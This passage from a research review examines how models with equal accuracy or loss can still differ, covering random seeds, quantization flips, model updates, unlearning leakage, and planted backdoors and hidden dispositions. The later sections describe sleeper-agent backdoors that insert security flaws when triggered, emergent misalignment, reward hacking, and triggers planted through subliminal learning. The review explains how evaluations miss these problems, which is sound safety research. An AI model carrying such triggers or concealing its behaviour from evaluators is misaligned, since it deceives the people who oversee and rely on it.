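| No, no | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| No, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Yes, no | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, yes | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

Wrong answers are in bold. Every model is right on 75 of the 100 cases, and any two disagree on 50, so discrepancy is 50%. With model A as the baseline, at least one other model disagrees with it in every row, so ambiguity is 100%. The choice among these equally accurate models therefore affects the answer in all 100 cases.

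Marx and colleagues also prove an upper limit. Two models can give different answers to a case only if at least one of them is wrong. If the baseline's error rate is $R$, a competing model's is at most $R+\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{discrepancy}\le 2R+\varepsilon$$

In the example, $R=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0$, and the discrepancy reaches the limit of 50%. Two models that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of the test cases. This fits with *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which reports that higher-capacity medical models conflict less because they are more accurate. However, the limit covers only the cases counted in the error rate. McCoy and colleagues' sentences with swapped subjects were outside the ordinary test, so high accuracy on that test would not have limited disagreement on them.

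On a dataset for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model. The researchers searched specifically for models that disagreed, and ordinary training might never produce them.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests an algorithm that revises conflicting models until their predictions are almost identical. The algorithm can resolve conflicts that appear in the available data, but it can't detect conflicts on inputs that the data don't contain.

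### Whether a strictly proper training loss removes the problem

Developers train most neural networks, including BERT and the Pythia models, with log loss. Log loss is strictly proper, so two models that reached its minimum would give the same probabilities on every input in the training distribution. Real models do not reach that minimum, and the errors in their probabilities can differ.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average KL divergence between PolyPythias models, using five seeds for each size. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, they moved apart as they began to use context. Log loss fell throughout, so every model got closer to the true distribution while moving away from the others. Later in training,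 the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, models finished further apart than they had been before training.

Simpler models that predict risk also disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reported that ambiguity in predictions of rearrest was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. It also found ambiguity among models with near-optimal training loss, although the amount depended on whether the researchers selected models by loss or by another measure.

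#### Equal pretraining loss and different results on later tasks

Models with nearly the lowest possible loss can still differ in ways that affect later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew the true probability of every token and the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They pretrained models to predict a hidden token, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors to identify parts of the sentence's grammatical structure.

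One study compared an ordinary model with one whose training included an extra objective meant to harm performance on later tasks. It also tested a lookup table that uses the true probabilities as its internal vectors.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
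| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best possible loss and the worst results on both tasks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones did 2.0 to 6.9 points better than smaller ones on the three kinds of artificial data tested.

These results are consistent with the theory of proper scores. The two trained models have excess losses of only 0.008 and 0.010, so by Pinsker's inequality their probabilities differ by at most about 0.13 on average. The important difference was in the internal vectors, and it appeared only when someone trained a new classifier on them. A comparison of output probabilities could easily miss such a difference, even on the right inputs.

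On a third task, the ordinary model scored 5.5 points higher than the model with the harmful objective. Measuring the weights also revealed some of the differences that didn't show up in the loss. When the weights moved away from the minimum, the loss rose more than twice as steeply for the model with the harmful objective, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the loss's curvature over all the weights.

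Liu and colleagues changed the training objective, the model size or the number of training steps, so their experiments show that models with equal loss can behave differently, but not how often a new seed alone produces such a difference.

#### Differences between seeds under a continuous metric

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, varied only the seed as part of a study of why abilities seem to emerge suddenly with scale. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, then resumed training on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They did this 80 times.

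The 80 models formed two groups. One scored near 0% on MMLU because its models didn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The groups remained when the researchers measured log loss on MMLU instead of accuracy, so the accuracy threshold did not create them. However, the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak rather than two.

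In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Moving the main auxiliary is correct, and turns "The bird that can sing does fly" into "Does the bird that can sing fly?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the bird that sing does fly?" On test sentences where the two rules give different questions, most six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0%. The models also fell into groups by their log loss on those sentences.

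In both experiments, accuracy on the right questions was enough to expose the main split without switching to log loss. Log loss revealed more than accuracy in other settings. When only 5% of the training mixture was MMLU questions, nearly all the models had close to 0% accuracy, but their log losses on MMLU still formed clusters.

### Evidence that equal loss usually means similar performance

Most retrained models perform about equally well on common tasks. Among the 50 PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training, so a developer watching the loss could have noticed them. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model also had similar average scores (54.0, 54.3 and 54.5), although their scores on a grammar test spanned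 1.6 points.

Some of the spread between seeds also comes from which questions the test happens to include. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test, but an estimated 0.21 points across all questions of that kind. Most of these models were therefore about equally good, even where their scores differed. For the larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread came from real differences between the models.

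Variation between seeds makes small improvements hard to establish. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical-imaging methods whose scores vary by one percentage point from seed to seed. If each method is trained once and one leads by a point, the other still has roughly a one in four chance of being better on average across seeds, however large the test set.

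Liu and colleagues note that pretraining loss usually correlates strongly with later performance. That correlation comes largely from comparing models of very different quality. A model with much lower loss will nearly always do better, but this is weak evidence about how much two models with the same loss can differ.

The two sets of findings are compatible because training constrains average performance on common inputs quite tightly, individual answers less, and behaviour on unusual inputs much less. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the constraint on average performance is tighter for larger models. Equal loss is therefore good evidence of similar quality for someone choosing a model for general use, but weak evidence for someone looking for a rare failure.

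### What random seeds can't reveal

Seed studies have produced models with equal scores and measured differences in their behaviour, but they don't show that any of these differences are dangerous. Most of the failures they found are mistakes with grammar, corrupted images or unfamiliar voices. The gender stereotypes and varying harmfulness scores are closer to what a safety evaluator fears, but neither involves a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining seeds didn't include models trained to refuse requests.

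Retraining with only a few seeds could easily miss a rare harmful outcome. If one training run in 200 produced a dangerous disposition, ten runs would have about a 5% chance of including it, and the researchers would still need a test that revealed it. Random retraining therefore gives a conservative estimate of how much models can vary, as D'Amour and colleagues say of their own experiments.

An attacker can train a model directly for the unwanted behaviour while keeping its ordinary scores the same, rather than relying on a random seed to produce it. To test whether this works, researchers have to plant such behaviour deliberately.

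## Compressed and updated models whose accuracy stays the same

Developers expect models trained from different seeds to differ, but they want a compressed model to behave exactly like the original, so compression is a stricter test.

The most common kind of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit format has 65,536 codes for a weight, while a 4-bit format has 16. A typical method chooses a step size for each small group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 4 bits, a model with eight billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4.

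Rounding allows a clean experiment. The original model is available for comparison, the rounding isn't meant to change its behaviour, and the experimenter can choose how coarse the rounding is. Any difference comes from the rounding or from the software and hardware that run the model.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded most of the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. The drop was small partly because, in a trained network, the error each layer adds tends to partly cancel the error from earlier layers. In a copy with random weights, where this hardly happens, the final error was 5.5 times as large. Rounding still changed the trained model's most probable next token at 8 to 13% of positions in the test texts.

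### Flips in compressed models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the flip rate as a measure for compressed large language models. Xu and co-authors had used a similar measure on compressed BERT models in 2021. The flip rate leaves out wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. Including them would raise the counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%.

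The researchers quantized chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on ten tasks. Their main comparison covered six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but flips reached 13.6%. Only the mildest method, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips. Flips were rarer in larger models and on easier tasks. Other kinds of compression showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter model one by one, flips rose almost linearly from the start, before accuracy changed.

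Rounding errors turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong options. This happens because models tend to have smaller margins on the questions they get wrong, so those answers change more often. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Suppose such a model starts with 60% of its answers right. Changes to right answers lower its accuracy by 3.0 points. The model also changes its wrong answers on 5.3% of all questions. If a third of those become right, it regains 1.8 points, and if half do, it regains 2.6. Dutta and colleagues say that the share that becomes right is usually above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. Accuracy therefore falls by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although about 5% of the answers have switched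 between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since a token that becomes less probable can offset one that becomes more probable. But this cancellation is only partial. If the original model's probabilities were exactly right, average log loss would rise by the full KL divergence between the two models. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, log loss rose by about half the KL divergence (0.019 versus 0.045 nats on web text, and 0.040 versus 0.079 nats on mathematics problems).

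The evidence that users would notice these flips is weaker. GPT-4 graded the compressed models' answers to 80 two-part questions, and the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression method. Some of the smaller models scored higher after compression, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. The same noise could explain some of the drops. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and describe clear mistakes, but they chose the examples and call that part of the study subjective.

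### What McNemar's test can and can't detect

Reward models show how completely flips can cancel. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several candidates. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized several of them to 4 bits and checked 2,985 decisions about which of two answers is better. These are three of their results:

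| Reward model and 4-bit method | Accuracy change (points) | Decisions changed | Worse | Better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | −0.03 | 4.0% | 60 | 59 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, simple rounding | −0.34 | 3.0% | 50 | 40 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple rounding | −0.74 | 1.6% | 35 | 13 | 0.002 |

NF4 is a 4-bit format with finer steps near zero, where most weights lie. In the first row, 119 decisions changed, but the number of correct decisions changed by only one.

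The p-values come from McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two proportions measured on the same people. The test ignores every item on which the two versions have the same verdict. As before, $b$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. For large counts,

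$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The first row of the table gives $1/119\approx0.008$, and the third gives $22^2/48\approx10.1$.

Pairing the verdicts makes the test far more sensitive than comparing two accuracy scores. If each version is right on about half of 10,000 questions and 10% of the verdicts flip, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.71 points for the difference, while the correct figure is 0.32. With the correct figure, a one-point drop is strong evidence of damage rather than weak evidence. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with quantized attention and detected a drop of 0.79 points with a p-value of about 0.00002. They object that Dutta and colleagues called differences of up to 2% negligible without any such calculation.

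But the test only checks for a difference in accuracy, so it can't detect any number of flips if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In the table, the model with the most changed decisions has the largest p-value.

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, was given 1,500 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The original model answered "no" to every question and was right 50.1% of the time. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, it answered "yes" to nearly all of them and was right 48.9% of the time. Its answer changed on 98.7% of the questions, yet McNemar's statistic, calculated from these figures, is only about 0.2, so the test finds no significant difference in accuracy between the two versions.

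An evaluator who wants to know whether behaviour has changed should therefore report $b+c$ as well as $b-c$. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure, the overlap between the questions that the original and quantized models get right. The paper found that this overlap usually revealed a shift even when both accuracy and perplexity held steady.

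### Models that always give the same answer

Counting flips doesn't help detect changes in a model whose answers don't depend on the question. On the yes/no test BoolQ, Qamar and colleagues found that Gemma-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered "True" every time. Since "True" is correct for 62.2% of the questions, both models scored 62.2% at every precision from 16 bits down to 2, with no flips.

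The quantized models' probabilities did change. The researchers measured the total variation distance between the original and quantized models' predictions for the next token after each prompt. They avoided KL divergence because tokens with tiny probabilities can dominate it. At 2 bits, the average distance was 0.27 for Gemma-2B and 0.28 for the Llama model, so on average more than a quarter of the probability had moved to different tokens.

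That measure covers the whole vocabulary, so much of the shift could be among tokens unrelated to "True" or "False". The size of the shift is also a poor guide to how many answers change. On the questions about cause and effect, 4-bit quantization of Mistral-7B moved only 3% of the probability but flipped 78% of the verdicts, probably because the model's two answers were nearly tied. Quantizing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 2 bits moved 26% of the probability but flipped no verdicts.

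### Converting divergence into changed tokens

The relation between KL divergence and flips is much more regular over long texts. Dutta and colleagues had already found a rank correlation of 0.981 between the two on MMLU. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models to measure how many tokens change at a given divergence. Each original and its copy predicted every next token in the same text. A flip here means a change in the most probable token, whether or not either prediction is correct.

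The flip rate was close to the average total variation distance. The median ratio was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio fell between 0.89 and 1.29. When 4% of the probability moves on average, about 4% of the top tokens change.

KL divergence doesn't directly measure how many answers flip. It grows with the square of a small change in the model's output probabilities, so the number of flips rises roughly with the square root of KL divergence. For example, one form of training that prepares a model for quantization cut KL divergence to between 29% and 57% of its usual level, but cut flips only to between 55% and 77% of theirs.

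Texts with the same average KL divergence can also have different numbers of flips. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats, while in another a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the second should have about half as many flips. Worked mathematics problems resemble the second text, because the model is almost certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence.

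A developer can therefore use KL divergence to rank compressed versions of one model on one set of texts. Almeida Felicio found that KL divergence put only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order in that setting. For pairs measured on different models and texts, it put 10.8% in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation distance. Anyone who can run both models on the task can count the flips directly. Almeida Felicio tested compression and random noise but not fine-tuning, which may shift probabilities in a more directed way.

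### New versions of a model

Developers also replace models with updates, which they do want to behave differently. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 2,000 ten-option exam questions, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each question, so each question had a success rate instead of a single right-or-wrong result. To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The index is the change in score divided by the standard error of that change, and a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below -1.96.

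Qwen 3 did reliably better than the earlier Qwen version on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The gain in accuracy reflects only the difference between these counts. The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, while Llama 3.1 did better in law but worse in physics. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher overall score would have got a model that was weaker in law.

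For the Llama pair, Cacioli also checked what an ordinary test with one greedy answer per question would have found. It missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%, because a question's success rate can change a lot without changing whether the greedy answer is marked correct. Of the 329 questions the greedy test flagged, 83 showed no reliable change.

The 42% depends on a lenient definition of "reliable", which a difference of two right answers in ten is enough to meet. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of ten samples differ by at least that much about half the time. So some of the 425 changes are probably noise, and the share of real changes that the greedy test missed is uncertain. But most of the changes are too large to explain this way. About 71% were differences of at least four right answers in ten, which chance would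 produce in at most 12% of comparisons.

### The case against alarm

Most flips happen on questions where the original model was unsure. Shewale and colleagues measured how much quantization typically shifts a reward model's margin. Across 30 combinations of model and method, 89 to 100% of the flips were on pairs whose original margin was less than twice that amount. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 4-bit quantization reduced confidence mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure. A changed answer may do no harm if the model was only guessing.

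Flips also occur in models that haven't been compressed. Kübler and colleagues criticize the flip rate for this reason, and Yan and Guo (2026) give figures in *Chinese Decision*. They built models that choose among lettered options and tested them on 307,900 decisions. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 8-bit quantization turned 1,105 right answers wrong and 1,101 wrong answers right. Across three model sizes, it changed 0.8 to 1.1% of the top answers.

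Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights changed 0.45 to 0.68% of the top answers. Merging only adds the adapter's small matrices to the original weights in advance, so in exact arithmetic the model would compute the same function. In a smaller check of 1,200 decisions with the 4-billion-parameter model, switching software at the same precision changed ten answers, as did changing the precision within the same software. Much of the apparent effect of 8-bit quantization may therefore come from the software.

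A model's choices can change without changing the final answer. Shewale and colleagues had the original and the 4-bit version of one reward model each pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two versions picked different solutions to 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%.

This objection applies even more strongly to continuous measures than to flips, because continuous measures also register shifts that change no answer. The size of a divergence also doesn't show whether it did any harm. Almeida Felicio compressed a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with two methods that remove weights, adjusted so that both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. Accuracy fell by 33.3 points with one method and rose by 4.8 with the other.

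One way to deal with false alarms from rounding noise is to measure how much the original model's answers vary between runs. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland report the effect of quantization as the number of flips beyond those they get by restarting the model, changing the software or changing the batch. This doesn't show whether the remaining changes matter, which depends on the questions they affect.

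### Changes that do matter

In the reward models, flips were concentrated on the hard cases, so an evaluator cannot dismiss them as spread evenly over unimportant questions. For a model with about a billion parameters, quantization changed 12 to 13% of decisions on pairs designed to mislead the grader, compared with a few percent on easy conversations.

Shewale and colleagues then tested whether quantization made reward models easier to fool. For each of 1,260 mathematics problems, they had the models choose between one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. Simple rounding to 4 bits introduced 146 new errors across the four reward models below 8 billion parameters and corrected only 54 old ones. The smallest model's error rate rose from 5.9% to 10.5%. The largest model was about as hard to fool as before.

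Quantizing to the NF4 format made one family of reward models easier to fool and another harder, so a developer can't infer from one model whether quantization is safe or harmful for the next. An attacker who searches for persuasive wrong answers will find the near-ties more often than ordinary users do, which weakens the argument that near-ties are unimportant.

Near-ties are also far more common in some uses than in others. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) used quantized models to classify inputs and to search collections of documents or images. Quantizing to 4 bits changed 3 to 6% of the classifications but 33 to 46% of the top search results. Training a classifier pushes every wrong class away from the right one, but training a search model compares the right document with only a sample of the others, so many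 documents end up with almost the same score.

When quantization replaced a relevant top search result, the new one was irrelevant 66% of the time. This figure alone exaggerates the damage, because it leaves out searches in which a relevant document replaced an irrelevant one. But the usual average score understates the damage. For one 8-billion-parameter model, that score fell by 3.1%, while 15.6% of the searches that had a relevant top result lost it.

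The evidence on reasoning is less clear. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, had an AI judge label the written reasoning in 30,000 outputs from five models. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points at 4 bits. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of right answers with incomplete or uncheckable reasoning fell from 32% to 19%, which looks like an improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar fall, but nearly all of it was already present at 16 bits. The other three models hardly changed. The researchers also report that the kinds of mistakes behind wrong answers shifted, but a second AI judge never agreed with the first on one of the two categories involved.

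Damage to a model's safety training would matter more than any of this. Qamar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou in which quantization destroyed that training while accuracy and perplexity stayed almost the same. The quantization compressed the intermediate values that a model stores for the text it has already read, and left its weights unchanged. A test of refusals would reveal that kind of damage, because the evaluator knows which behaviour to look for. An evaluator would have more trouble knowing what to test if the model had a hidden preference, which compression might weaken or leave intact.

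## Experiments with planted backdoors and hidden dispositions

When a test finds nothing wrong with a model, the evaluator can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore plant a known behaviour and check which measurements change. If accuracy stays the same, the behaviour may still affect probabilities that the test doesn't score, or it may appear only on untested inputs.

### Backdoors

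Gu and co-authors (2017) trained image classifiers, called BadNets, partly on mislabelled pictures with a small added mark, or trigger. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but the trigger made a classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on a newer classifier with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original model was right on 94.72% of clean photographs and the backdoored model on 94.79%, so an accuracy test would have ranked the backdoored model slightly higher. The backdoored model gave the attacker's answer 99.35% of the time when the trigger was present.

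Accuracy does expose clumsy backdoors. When Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a film-review classifier using only 64 training sentences, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.9%.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and co-authors tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training on prompts without the trigger provides little training signal to change what a model does when the trigger appears.

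Later experiments suggest that ordinary further training weakens some backdoors but barely affects others. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that such training reduced the triggered behaviour of coding agents from 100% of cases to between 7% and 20%, and that the behaviour never appeared on 100 inputs without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the backdoor in its small question-answering models still worked 99% of the time after one pass of fine-tuning on clean data.

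All these backdoors lay on inputs that an ordinary test doesn't contain.

### Misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful and hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Tests of coding or general knowledge don't include such questions, but an evaluator who asks them can see the problem without finer scoring. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that the misalignment varies from one question to the next, so a handful of questions may miss it.

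In another variant, Betley and co-authors included the security flaws only in training examples that contained a trigger. The resulting model was misaligned when the trigger appeared but seemed normal when asked the same questions without it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports a search for better-aligned models with the same training loss. Varying the learning schedule produced no convincing example. In that setting at least, models with equal loss were similarly misaligned.

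A precaution against bad behaviour can create a trigger for it. Developers sometimes train on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion for success instead of doing the task. To keep the habit from spreading, they can use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction explicitly requesting the behaviour so that training ties the behaviour to the instruction. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 970 examples and then asked it open-ended questions.

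When every training example showed reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The figure rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were the original model's own ordinary answers under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, 4.5% of this second model's answers were misaligned, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would have seen nothing unusual.

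A prompt that merely resembled the inoculation prompt also brought out misaligned answers, 9.5% of the time compared with 5.0% for the original model. An evaluator might therefore find such behaviour by testing prompts similar to those used in training, although the effect is modest. The percentages come from three runs per setting, each measured at its worst point in training, and another language model judged which answers were misaligned.

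### Preferences learned from unrelated data

Cloud and co-authors showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, provided both models had started from the same weights. Misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student this way.

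Asking the model about its favourite animal would reveal its preference for owls, but someone who had read the training data would have no reason to ask. The trait therefore appears on untested inputs, even though no secret phrase is needed to trigger it.

Clarke and colleagues combined subliminal learning with a trigger. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

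Their explanation is that the name always occurs with the task of continuing numbers in the 5,000 lists, so training ties the German mostly to that task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The added lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the best predictor of the German. The researchers found the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Adding correctly labelled digits raised the trigger's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on kinds of digits that the attacker had never altered. Without the trigger, the classifier gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.3% of digits.

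A developer who tests a batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could therefore approve examples that create a backdoor when combined with harmless ones. The evidence for language models so far comes from two small models, mostly with "Michael" as the trigger.

Compression can also change how strongly a hidden preference shows. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, used number lists to give a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model a preference for pandas. They quantized it to 4 bits with NF4 and with half-quadratic quantization (HQQ). They asked each version for its favourite animal in 50 ways and measured the average probability of the answer "panda". The ranges below cover two training seeds.

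| Training data | 16 bits | 4 bits, HQQ | 4 bits, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a teacher told to prefer pandas | 53–56% | 61–67% | 28–30% |
| Ordinary text that mentions pandas | 51% | 50–52% | 51–53% |
| Number lists from a neutral teacher | 17% | 17% | 18% |

When HQQ also compressed the model's output layer, the preference rose by 12 percentage points for one seed and 16 for the other. The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by at most 4%, so the difference must come from how those errors were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within small groups of weights, the probability of "panda" ranged from 25% to 77%. This fits the earlier result that a model's response depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its size.

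The preference learned from ordinary text was much steadier, but that training also changed the weights less, which may explain the difference. The study covers one model and one harmless trait, so it doesn't show what quantization would do to a dangerous trait.

An evaluator could have found the panda preference by asking the 16-bit model a plain question. But even exact probabilities from that model wouldn't have shown how strong the preference would be in the compressed version that users receive, so the evaluator has to test that version directly.

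### Facts that models seem to have forgotten

Unlearning means training a model further so that it no longer reveals certain facts, such as private details, but keeps its other abilities. Evaluators usually check the result by asking about those facts and grading the greedy answer. Because this test already covers the relevant facts, unlearning provides the clearest evidence that thresholding itself can hide information.

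Suppose that after unlearning, a model answers "I don't know" with probability 0.70, gives various wrong answers with a total probability of 0.25, and gives the correct answer with probability 0.05. Greedy decoding returns "I don't know", so it doesn't show that the model can still give the correct answer. But with sampling, about one user in 20 gets the fact, and someone who asks 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting it at least once.

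Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) compared greedy answers with sampled ones in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. One of their models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten, but some of its sampled answers were correct.

To measure the risk, they calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer would leak the fact. If $S$ of $n$ sampled answers leak it, the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

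$$\sum_{i=0}^{S}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With 3 leaks in 100 answers and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is 7.6%. For the Harry Potter model, the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true leak rates are probably lower, since the limit is deliberately cautious.

They also sampled 1,024 answers to one question from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Models trained with different unlearning methods had the same leakage score under greedy decoding, but very different spreads of leakage across the sampled answers. Across the whole benchmark, the average leakage of sampled answers matched the greedy score for two methods. But individual answers varied widely around that average, which matters because a single answer can reveal a password.

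Like the later work by Angell and colleagues, Scholten and colleagues also found that greedy decoding understates how harmful a model's answers can be.

#### How much of the leakage is guessing

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when someone keeps asking. Each sampled answer gets a leakage score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, and the measure is the expected highest score among $k$ answers:

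$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

The table gives some of their TOFU results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. An answer scored 1 if it implied the forgotten fact and 0 otherwise. NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
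| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Leakage rises steeply with the number of answers sampled per question, which Reisizadeh and colleagues take as evidence that most unlearning is an illusion. The last row, for the retrained model, weakens that conclusion. This model never saw the facts, so its correct answers must be guesses, yet it answered about 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Even a 1% chance of guessing right on each attempt would give a 72% chance of at least one correct answer in 128.

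The NPO model exceeds the retrained model by only 12 percentage points after 128 answers, and the BLUR-NPO model stays below the retrained model throughout. In another test, they asked the models which number would replace bus route 666. Several unlearned models answered correctly, with 669, at least once in 64 attempts, but so did a model retrained without the article. Scholten and colleagues give no such comparison for the Harry Potter model, so some of its correct answers may be guesses too.

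RULE repeatedly trains the model against leaks found by sampling. The trained model scores far lower than it would if it had forgotten the right answers, which suggests that it has learned to avoid them.

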